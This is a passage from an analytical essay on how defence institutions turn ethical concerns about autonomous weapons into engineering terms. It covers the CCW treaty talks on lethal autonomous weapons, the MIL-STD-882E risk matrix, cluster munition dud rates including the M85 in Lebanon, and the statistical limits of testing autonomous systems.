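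JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is the ministry's internal rulebook for putting those principles into practice. It requires teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and each defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Because this approach relies more on named people than on numbers, it can address concerns that have no metric, such as where the drone patrols, but only if the officer is willing to delay a project that colleagues want.

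*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The attributes of dependability include reliability, safety and maintainability. If Ryan is right, engineers can use these attributes to justify relying on a system but not trusting it.

After a 2019 workshop in Canberra, Australian defence scientists Devitt, Gan, Scholz and colleagues (2021) published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which uses procurement paperwork to apply ethical principles. It is a research report rather than binding policy. The report frames its principles as questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how it can be trusted, how people can use it lawfully and how people record its actions. A project team works through a checklist and a risk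 matrix. For riskier projects, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan.

The plan follows a data item description, the standard form a defence buyer uses to specify a document that the contractor must deliver. A contractor may ignore a principle on a website, but failing to deliver a document listed in the contract can cost it money. But the contractor is writing about its own product, and it is far easier for the buyer to check that every heading is filled in than that the answers are honest. In the risk matrix, the team rates the risk to the *project's objectives* if an ethical issue goes unaddressed. The team could interpret "objectives" broadly, but a danger to villagers that does not threaten the project could get a low score. Such plans resemble the ethical assurance arguments that some researchers want to add to safety cases.

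### Whether a principle needs a test

Supporters of testable requirements can point out that almost any weapon is compatible with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Under that wording, an engineer who suspects that a classifier is biased has only her opinion against the programme manager's. If the contract caps false alarms for each group, the manager must produce the results or ask for an exemption, which leaves a record. The dam builders Porter describes also became easier to challenge once they had to show their calculations.

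Critics worry that after the weapon passes its tests, "equitable" can come to mean a gap of at most one percentage point. An engineer who then asks why every patrol flies over the same villages may hear that the team has already dealt with bias. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, as with Cohn's analysts.

These positions are compatible if failing a test can block a weapon but passing is not enough to approve it. The senior reviewers could treat test results this way, since they can refuse a weapon that has passed every test. Whether they would depends on institutional habits, so it can't be determined with a better metric.

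### Predictability and human control in Geneva

Governments have argued over the same vocabulary in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members gave a group of government experts three years, starting in 2024, to formulate elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block proposed wording.

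The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for "due regard for ethical considerations". It also listed more concrete measures, such as limits on target types, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. It did not contain the words "reliable" or "predictable". By July 2026, the draft report required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be reliable and predictable, and separately required human judgement and control.

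The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to keep both the testing and reliability requirements. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described them as essential to meaningful human control. This is a good argument for the engineering terms, since a commander can hardly limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour she cannot anticipate.

The ICRC did not think reliability settled which targets a machine may attack. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and a rule restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of an object this rule would exclude is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A machine could recognise the bus correctly both times and still kill its civilian passengers.

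The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister as saying that 128 states joined the consensus. The text had changed a great deal in the last hours. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats deleted the requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that they removed the references to ethical considerations and to human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

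Governments that wanted a free hand reportedly cut both the ethical language and the phrase "predictable and reliable", which suggests that the phrase was a real constraint. If engineering terms served only to hide ethical questions, these governments should have kept them. This evidence is limited because the diplomats' reasons are not on record, and they may have objected to detailed obligations of any kind. The Pentagon's directive contains provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June, with a 90-day deadline, but 凤凰网 notes that the government had published no new version by late September.

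The group kept human control in its report. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting in September and listed a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law, along with measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records that Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods. This would let a government endorse human control without changing any weapon. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

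According to Lundgren and Wood (2026) in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the experts also agreed on a definition that covers any system able to find and attack a target by itself "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood consider this definition far too broad, because a weapon built only to destroy equipment can also kill people when debris falls on a town.

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The convention's Review Conference did not start such negotiations in November. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives a critical account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* of how the mandate weakened overnight. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text proposed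 to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

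### Benchmarks for objectivity

By then the Pentagon had changed what it meant by "responsible AI". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the renamed department, issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Its passage on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department, and that it must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objectively truthful answers. He gave the chief digital and AI officer 90 days to establish benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion.

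The 2023 directive had told this same office to help make "equitable" testable, and the procedure is much the same. Officials start with a value, here objectivity, choose a metric to represent it, and reject products that score too low. The memo hides little because Hegseth was open about his values, but a benchmark could hide more. A purchasing officer who reads that a model scored 94 out of 100 for objectivity will not see who wrote the questions.

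Facts can settle more of an image-recognition test than of a truthfulness test. A tester can usually find out whether the man in a photograph was holding a rifle or a shovel. A truthfulness benchmark can be used to check a model's answer about the range of a missile, but if the question is whether the invasion of Iraq was justified, someone has to decide which answer counts as correct. The tester could avoid this by checking whether the model argues equally well for both sides, but a model could pass that check without being truthful, for example by being even-handed about whether the Earth is flat.

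Critics of the memo who welcomed bias metrics under the previous administration therefore cannot object merely because officials are turning a political value into a score. They can object to the value itself or argue that the benchmark does not measure objectivity. To make the second argument, they would need to see the benchmark's questions and answer key, just as a villager's lawyer would need to see which groups the testers had listed.

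## Failure rates and acceptable risk

Once engineers have estimated a failure rate, someone has to decide whether it is low enough. American defence programmes make that decision under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard that covers systems from trucks to missiles. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in a Pentagon presentation titled *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, link the standard to Directive 3000.09, whose design requirements for autonomous weapons refer to it.

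### From a hazard to a signature

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, the standard's word for an unplanned event that kills or injures people, destroys property or damages the environment. A leaking fuel line is a hazard, and the fire it could start is a mishap. Engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, and how and where people will use the system. They record each one in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can read.

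Next they grade severity. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal and Negligible cover lesser injuries and losses.

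The table therefore grades deaths and financial losses on the same scale. Any one of the listed results is enough to make a mishap Catastrophic, so a death qualifies even if the equipment involved is worthless. For that reason, the table doesn't quite price a life at $10 million. But the top category has no upper limit. A mishap that kills one person gets the same grade as one that kills a thousand, or as the loss of an empty aircraft worth $10 million.

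The engineers then assign a probability level and look up the risk in a matrix. The levels have verbal definitions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for Remote. The figures below come from an optional appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
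| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist, and no amount of training or warning can move a hazard to that level. A hazard that could kill someone can therefore never be rated Low while it exists.

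The team should eliminate each hazard if possible. Otherwise it should reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design, then by adding safety devices, then warnings, and as a last resort through training and procedures. Before anyone exposes people to a known hazard, an official must formally accept the remaining risk. A separate Pentagon instruction specifies which officials may accept which risks, with the highest reserved for the most senior.

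### A fire engine in the matrix

A drone that hunts rocket launchers might sometimes mistake a fire engine for one. The hazard is the classifier's error, and the mishap is a strike that kills the fire crew. If engineers expect one such strike in every 2,000 sorties, the risk matrix rates the risk as Serious, because a death is Catastrophic and a probability of 1 in 2,000 is Remote.

The team could eliminate the hazard by building a drone that attacks only vehicles emitting a military radar signal, but the launchers may not emit one. The team instead adds a second sensor, which lowers the expected rate to one strike in 20,000 sorties. The sensor prevents nine out of ten of these deaths, but 1 in 20,000 still counts as Remote, so the risk is still Serious. The programme then asks the designated official to accept the risk.

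For Serious and High risks, a "user representative" must also agree. When the military fields a weapon, the representative is a command or agency that represents the people who will use it. During a test, it is the command responsible for the people exposed, so soldiers on a test range have somebody to object on their behalf, while the fire crew has nobody.

The grade also depends on whether the engineers calculate the probability per sortie or over a drone's life. If each drone flies 200 sorties in its life, its chance of ever hitting a fire engine, before the team adds the second sensor, is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which counts as Probable and raises the risk to High. The appendix allows either measure, along with others such as flight hours and miles driven. The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions, but an official who sees only the word "Serious"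 cannot tell which measure the engineers chose.

### Which deaths are mishaps, and which risks are acceptable

The standard defines a mishap as "an event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury", or other listed harm. If the drone kills forty armed herders because planners told it to attack every man with a rifle, their deaths are intentional, so they do not count as a mishap and the weapon's hazard log would have no entry for them.

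The only planned harm that the definition counts as a mishap is "negative environmental impacts from planned events." A strike that went as intended could therefore be logged as a mishap if it polluted a stream. The drafters may well have been thinking of test ranges and waste disposal, but they were able to extend the term to planned harm, and they did so for the environment but not for people.

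Leaving intended deaths out of a safety standard is sensible. Safety engineers don't choose targets, and if the standard graded every enemy soldier's death as a Catastrophic mishap, any weapon that worked as intended would fail. The omission does harm only if someone later cites the safety approval as evidence that the targets were acceptable.

Deaths that planners foresee but do not want are harder to classify. If a commander attacks a launcher knowing that the blast will probably kill a family next door, the family's deaths are unintentional in one ordinary sense but hardly unplanned. The standard defines a mishap in terms of intention and a hazard in terms of planning, and does not reconcile the two.

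The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under this definition, the authority cannot accept an unacceptable risk, because accepting it makes it acceptable. The previous edition, *MIL-STD-882D* (2000), required a level of risk acceptable to the authority "as defined by the system user or customer", within the limits of law and treaties. Neither wording gives the people at risk a say in what counts as acceptable.

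The standard's definition of acceptable risk is circular, but it makes clear that how much risk to impose on strangers is a decision, and the standard assigns that decision to a person who has to sign. An official can refuse a Medium risk because the exposed people gain nothing from it, and a journalist or court can later ask who signed. To that extent, the process absorbs the ethical question. It starts to hide the question when a briefing calls the risk "acceptable" without saying who accepted it, which makes acceptability look like a property of the weapon that engineers discovered. AI companies that accept risks from their own models face the same question of who should sign.

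The standard lets organisations adapt the matrix, including its labels, with formal approval. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP* labels the standard's Serious risks Medium. The centre's commander can accept a High risk without first consulting anyone outside the centre, and two higher safety offices learn of it within five working days. A test centre mostly endangers its own staff and equipment, which makes local control easier to defend than it would be for a weapon in use.

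### What "autonomous" means for software

Under the standard, engineers mostly do not estimate the probability of software failure. Determining how likely a single software function is to fail is "difficult at best", and they cannot rely on historical data as they can for hardware. Instead, they assess how much control the software has and how severe the worst mishap could be, and use both to decide how thoroughly to check it.

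The highest of the safety standard's five control categories is "autonomous". It covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when neither a person nor an independent mechanism can detect a problem and safely intervene in time. In Directive 3000.09, the term instead concerns who selects the target. Software that adjusts a jet engine too quickly for a pilot to correct could be autonomous under the safety standard without choosing a target. A drone that chose its own targets might be only semi-autonomous under that standard if a reliable safety mechanism had time to stop each strike.

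Autonomous or semi-autonomous software that could cause a death gets a criticality index of 1, the most demanding level. The programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. The two categories differ only when the worst outcome is Critical, such as a permanent partial disability. Autonomous software then still gets a 1, but semi-autonomous software gets a 2, which does not require code analysis. Software that could cause a death also gets a 2 if a person has to complete each command and the system has independent backups.

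If the programme skips the checks for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal case for accepting a High risk. According to the guidance, an index of 1 does not make a design unacceptable. It calls for more resources but does not require anyone to decide whether the software should have that control.

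Code analysis also suits some software better than others. An engineer can read the rule that closes a fuel valve above a certain pressure. But most of the behaviour of a neural network that recognises rocket launchers depends on millions of learned numbers, and reading the code that multiplies them would reveal little about whether the network would mistake a fire engine for a launcher.

### Civilian harm enters the standard

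MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition, already required engineers to consider effects on "the public", but its foreword referred to protecting personnel, equipment and property. In August 2022 the secretary of defense approved an action plan on civilian harm and called protecting civilians a "moral imperative". One action required updating the standard. Safety reviews of future weapons were to cover features that could spare civilians, such as a way to abort an attack after launch, make an unexploded weapon safe, or adjust the size of the blast.

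The department issued the update on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023) lists the changes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, a consultant's presentation to a defence industry conference. The update added a commitment to "mitigating risk of civilian harm" to the foreword and an entry for civilian harm to the definitions. It also added civilian harm requirements, between electromagnetic effects and pollution, to the examples of requirements that programmes should identify and pass on to contractors. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap, the severity table or the matrix, and the new wording quoted there does not mention abort, render-safe or adjustable blast.

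The new definition matters more than the short list suggests because it covers civilian deaths and injuries from military operations during hostilities, whether or not they were intended. The herders were civilians with rifles, so their deaths count as civilian harm even though they are neither mishaps nor, under Directive 3000.09, failures. An engineer could cite the standard to propose a requirement that the drone transmit an image before attacking a group of men, and the contractor would have to meet that requirement once it was in the contract. The definition does not help anyone who objects to a machine selecting enemy soldiers as targets.

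The organisation meant to support such requirements then shrank. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had mostly completed seven of the action plan's eleven objectives by February 2025 (DoD OIG 2026). That month, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices had already stopped funding a planned civilian harm database and holding steering committee meetings, and had lost or reassigned many of the specialists. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

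In *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Rose and Allam (2026) report that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the program was cut, and that it may be partly restored in response to the reaction. The timing does not show that the cuts caused the deaths, since the country was also fighting more.

The most recent version of the standard listed in one catalogue is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which includes the wording on civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering a new edition, 882F.

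### What the matrix gets wrong

The fire engine example showed one weakness of risk matrices. The "remote" category covers probabilities from one in a million to one in a thousand, so a team can make a weapon ten times safer without improving its grade. A manager short of money may then reasonably question whether to buy the second sensor.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one mishap would kill 1,000 people and has a probability of nine in ten million, which makes it Improbable and the risk Medium. Another would kill one person and has a probability of two in a million, which makes it Remote and the risk Serious. The first has 450 times as many expected deaths, but a programme that fixes Serious risks before Medium ones will start with the second. Giving extra weight to disasters could justify some departures from ranking by expected deaths, but it can't justify this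 one, because the matrix ranks the deadlier mishap lower.

Engineers can lower the assessed risk by dividing a hazard in two. If the drone would hit a fire engine 1.5 times in 1,000 sorties, the hazard is Occasional and the risk is High. If the team logs "misidentification by day" and "misidentification by night" separately, at 0.75 in 1,000 each, both hazards are Remote and their risks are Serious. A less senior official can then accept the risks, though the fire crews are no safer. The division isn't necessarily dishonest, because day and night cameras may need different fixes.

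The matrix is still useful early in a programme, when nobody has good data, because a rough sort is better than working through hazards in the order people thought of them. The standard also gives priority to measured frequencies where they exist. The errors matter most when officials treat the colour of a cell as a measurement of the risk.

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), does not use probabilities. It treats safety as a control problem, which suits her examples of accidents in which no part failed. The people involved first list the losses they want to prevent. Analysts then draw a diagram showing who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous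 case could arise and write constraints to prevent it.

Firing is dangerous when the vehicle the drone targets is a fire engine. The drone might fire on one because the training images never showed a fire engine with its ladder raised, because the map of emergency routes is a day old, or because the operator's screen displays the label "launcher" without the picture. In all three cases, every component could be working to specification. The analysts might respond by prohibiting the drone from firing unless it has received a current map within the past hour.

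STPA can absorb more of the ethical question because its first step, listing the losses to prevent, is open-ended. Someone could list "a machine selects a person to kill" as a loss, and the only constraint that would prevent it is to take that choice away from the machine. But if a ministry invites only its own engineers, the list may end up much like the severity table. STPA also produces no figure for outsiders to test, and it is less useful to an official who can afford only one of two fixes.

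### The 1% target for cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters small explosives, known as submunitions or bomblets. Some fail to explode on impact, and these duds can kill years later, when a farmer ploughs a field or a child picks one up. Nobody intends those deaths, so they are mishaps under MIL-STD-882E, and governments could discuss them as a reliability problem.

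In January 2001 US Defense Secretary William Cohen set a target that new submunitions entering full production from fiscal 2005 should work at least 99% of the time. The target did not apply to the existing stockpile. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates extended the idea from production to use. After 2018, American forces would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded "after arming".

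Before dud-rate targets, the moral question was whether an army may scatter explosives over land where civilians live or will return to live. The targets replaced it with a question about manufacturing. A dud rate also leaves out how many submunitions an army fires, so a low rate can still leave many duds. According to Human Rights Watch, a typical volley of six M26 rockets releases 3,864 submunitions over an area with a radius of one kilometre. A full launcher load of twelve rockets releases 7,728, which would leave about 77 duds at a rate of 1% and about 773 at 10%.

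The severity and probability tables would give contradictory grades here, depending on whether the risk is counted per bomblet or per launcher load. Suppose one dud in fifty eventually kills somebody. At a 1% dud rate, each bomblet has a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a dud that kills somebody, which is Remote, so the risk is Serious. The expected number of deaths per launcher load is about 1.5, so the probability level is Frequent and the risk is High.

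A dud rate also does not measure the harm done by the attack itself. If every bomblet worked, all 7,728 would explode during the attack, across an area that might include a village, so greater reliability would increase the danger to anyone there at the time.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The best case for a technical solution was the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a backup fuse designed to destroy it if it fails to explode on impact. Its makers and several governments claimed a failure rate below 1%. Some states wanted the treaty then under negotiation to exempt bomblets with such fuses, or any whose failure rate met a limit such as 1%.

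Norway had treated its own stockpile of cluster munitions as a question of reliability. Human Rights Watch records that in May 2006 the Norwegian defence ministry suspended their use until it had tested their failure rates. Slightly more than 1% of the M85 submunitions failed in that year's tests, but Norway still extended the suspension.

Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in the 2006 war, and King, Dullum and Østern examined the strike sites in *M85* (2007). At the three sites with enough data for firm figures, the failure rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. They put the general rate at around 10%, roughly ten times the claimed maximum of 1%. If 1,000 bomblets land in a field, that means about 100 duds rather than 10, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

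The backup fuse helped less than would be expected from a simple calculation. If each fuse fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail only one time in a hundred. But King and colleagues found many bomblets with damage that had prevented them from arming, so neither fuse could work. Some had been damaged by ejection from the shell or excessive spin, and others by collisions or fragments from a neighbour's explosion. Larger firing charges made shells spin faster and produced more duds. Tests had often used hard ground, where the main fuse works well, so the backup was largely untested.

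The report's publisher and funder both had an interest in the outcome. Norwegian People's Aid, which published it, is a mine-clearance charity that opposed the exemption, and the Norwegian foreign ministry, which paid for it, had launched the treaty talks. The bomblets in Lebanon were about 15 years old, compared with eight or nine for those in the Norwegian tests, so age may explain part of the gap. On the other hand, the researchers excluded containers that had failed to open properly, and conditions in Lebanon were fairly good for the bomblets. Even half their estimated rate would have been five times the claimed maximum. They also acknowledged that the M85 had done significantly better than older American bomblets.

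Britain had used the M85 around Basra, Iraq, in 2003. Norwegian People's Aid estimated that British forces fired about 100,000 of them, which would have left 1,000 duds at a 1% failure rate and 10,000 at the 10% rate found in Lebanon. *Out of Balance* (2011), a review of British policy by the campaign group Article 36, accused the government of repeating manufacturers' low rates while neglecting to gather field data and ignoring what it had. Officials who kept using the lower figure had less reason to check it.

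Some governments also narrowed the definition of failure by counting only "dangerous" duds, meaning those whose fuses had armed. In *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, Norwegian People's Aid gives an example in which 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail, but only 35 of those are armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the dangerous dud rate is 0.7%, which meets a 1% limit. Read literally, the words "after arming" in the 2008 American policy also allow unarmed duds to be excluded.

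The Norwegian army expected to show that unarmed dud bomblets were harmless. Its researchers put some in concrete mixers to imitate rough handling, and about 24% exploded, destroying 32 mixers. Shaking or striking a bomblet could restart its stalled arming sequence. A mixer handles bomblets more roughly than most children would, so the 24% does not measure the danger of picking one up, but the test refutes the claim that an unarmed dud is safe.

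### How the treaty used engineering criteria

In Oslo in February 2007, governments negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions began from an ethical standard, a ban on cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They then had to decide which ones did. King and colleagues objected to using a maximum failure rate, though it seemed to offer a clear dividing line. They argued that nobody could verify compliance, because tests had not predicted results in combat, so each state and manufacturer would in effect judge its own weapons.

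The cluster munitions treaty that states adopted in Dublin in May 2008 contains no failure-rate test. It bans bomblets with backup fuses along with the rest. Borrie (2009) notes in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations, that France, for instance, withdrew a shell with 63 self-destructing submunitions when it signed.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban if they meet certain engineering criteria. The munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it. In practice the exemption covers certain sensor-fuzed munitions, typically artillery shells with two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles as they descend.

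These criteria avoid the main weakness of the 1% target. A shell with nine submunitions can leave at most nine duds. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions in a warehouse, but a combat failure rate is only known after a war. The criteria are also a good example of an engineering process absorbing an ethical question, because the negotiators chose them to meet an ethical aim they had already stated, which covered the effects of the attack as well as the duds.

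To qualify for the exclusion, a submunition must detect its own target, an ability that worries many critics of autonomous weapons. The negotiators were trying to stop explosives from spreading indiscriminately, and a submunition that detects and attacks a single tank is an improvement for that purpose. Their criteria did not address the ethical question of whether a machine should select the tank.

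### The limit moves

The United States did not join the treaty and kept its 1% policy until November 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan dropped it thirteen months before the deadline. Forces could keep and use older cluster munitions until better ones replaced them, with no fixed date. The bomblets had not improved, but the department now treated as acceptable a risk it had planned to stop accepting, as the definition in MIL-STD-882E allows. The department argued that it had too few replacements and that giving up the weapons would leave its troops worse off in a major war. That is a serious argument about the weapons' military value, but it has no bearing on how many duds they leave.

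In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells with cluster munitions. The Pentagon said tests had shown a dud rate of no more than 2.35%. This was above Congress's 1% limit for exports, which President Biden waived. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, by Norwegian People's Aid, identifies the shells as M864s, whose bomblets have no self-destruct mechanism. The charity considered a dud rate of at least 20% more realistic, based on its experience clearing the same types in Iraq and Lebanon. Each shell carries 72 bomblets, so a thousand shells would leave about 1,700 duds by the Pentagon's figure and at least 14,400 by the charity's.

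Neither figure was measured on those shells in Ukraine. The second decimal place in 2.35% suggests more precision than any test can establish for a muddy field, and the charity's estimate comes from other wars and perhaps from older or worse-stored ammunition. The table applies each rate to the same 7,728 bomblets.

| Dud rate | Where the rate comes from | Duds left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | US targets of 2001 and 2008 | 77 |
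| 2.35% | Pentagon figure for the shells sent to Ukraine | 182 |
| 10% | King and colleagues' estimate for the M85 in Lebanon | 773 |
| 20% | Norwegian People's Aid's minimum for the shells sent to Ukraine | 1,546 |
| 23% | Highest test result that Human Rights Watch reports for the M26 rocket's own bomblets | 1,777 |

The strongest argument for the transfer did not depend on the dud rate. Ukraine's government had asked for the shells to defend its own territory, where Russia was already using cluster munitions. Its citizens would live with both the duds and the result of the war, and they had elected the government that made the choice. Lebanese villagers had no such connection to the decision to fire M85s at them, and that difference would remain even if the dud rates were identical.

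Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the third-highest annual total since monitors began counting in 2010. B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), a Danish news report on the annual monitoring study, puts the civilian share at 87%. Most victims were in Ukraine. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used the weapons that year, and none had signed the treaty banning them.

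The treaty is losing some support. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member countries and describes the ban as under pressure, and ICRC's *The humanitarian case for universalizing the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2026) urges the rest to join. Lithuania, which borders Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, has left. Its September 2024 notice of withdrawal, like other official statements, cited "significant advancements" in the technology since 2008, including better self-destruct mechanisms.

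The claim revived the argument over the M85, and Norwegian People's Aid republished the 2007 study. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) denies that any manufacturer can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat, and adds that 1% would still be too many. At that rate, the cluster munitions used in southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left roughly 40,000 duds. The notice also answers the common reply that all weapons leave some duds, by comparing a missile that has a single warhead with a version that has 950 submunitions. If 10% of the warheads and 10% of the submunitions failed, 500 of the first missile would leave 50 duds and 500 of the second would leave 47,500.

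## What tests of autonomous systems measure

The M85 bomblet did well in tests and then failed in Lebanon about ten times as often as its makers had claimed. Test designers must choose how many trials to run, in which situations, and what to count as the right answer, and a bad choice on any of these can let a bad weapon score well.

Suppose a contractor reports that its drone flew 300 test sorties, attacked a rocket launcher on each one and never fired at anything else. A buyer still doesn't know whether the range had any vehicles the drone could have mistaken for launchers, such as fire engines. The testers also knew which vehicles were launchers because they had parked them there themselves, while a commander in a war may not know.

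### How many trials

A system can pass every trial and still be dangerous, because a rare fault may not have come up yet. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

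p ≈ 3/n

After 300 sorties without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100, which is three divided by the number of sorties. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. Fifty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to about 6%.

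The rule also works for hours of use. If the failure rate is constant, the upper bound on it after T hours without a failure is about 3/T. To show that a system fails no more than once per million hours, testers need about three million hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years to accumulate them, and a thousand aircraft would take about four months. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours. If engineers then fixed the fault, the earlier hours would not, strictly speaking, count towards the new version of the software.

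In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that people's lives depend on. Such software may be allowed only one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one in about ten billion hours on average. At that rate, testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years.

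They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to correct errors as tests reveal them and extrapolate from the improving trend. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams each write a version of the program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, several mediocre programs could make one extremely reliable system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

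Butler and Finelli called the result a "terrible bind" in which engineers could either accept a much weaker requirement or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Autonomous software may be reliable even if tests cannot show that it is. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable but argues that tests could not have established this. Confidence in airliners comes largely from their service record, because manufacturers change designs slowly, airlines fly them for an enormous number of hours, and investigators study the crashes. A new autonomous weapon has no such record and could build one only through extensive use in war.

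Sufficient testing is easier for decisions to fire than for flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach even the one-in-a-billion level in 1.3 years, though they doubted that many real-time systems were like this. A drone may classify images many times a second, but it might decide whether to fire only once or twice per sortie, and a simulator could present it with thousands of such decisions a day. If the limit is one wrong engagement in 1,000, testers would need roughly 3,000 trials without an error, which is feasible. It is harder to ensure that the simulated decisions resemble the real ones.

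### Which situations

Test coverage is the share of a system's possible situations that its tests have exercised. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists some of the factors that can vary, including cloud, sun angle, vegetation, snow, pedestrians, wildlife, friendly forces and enemy actions. It estimates that the possible combinations number in the "billions to trillions". Just twenty factors with three settings each give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, which would take about 110 years to run at one simulated test per second.

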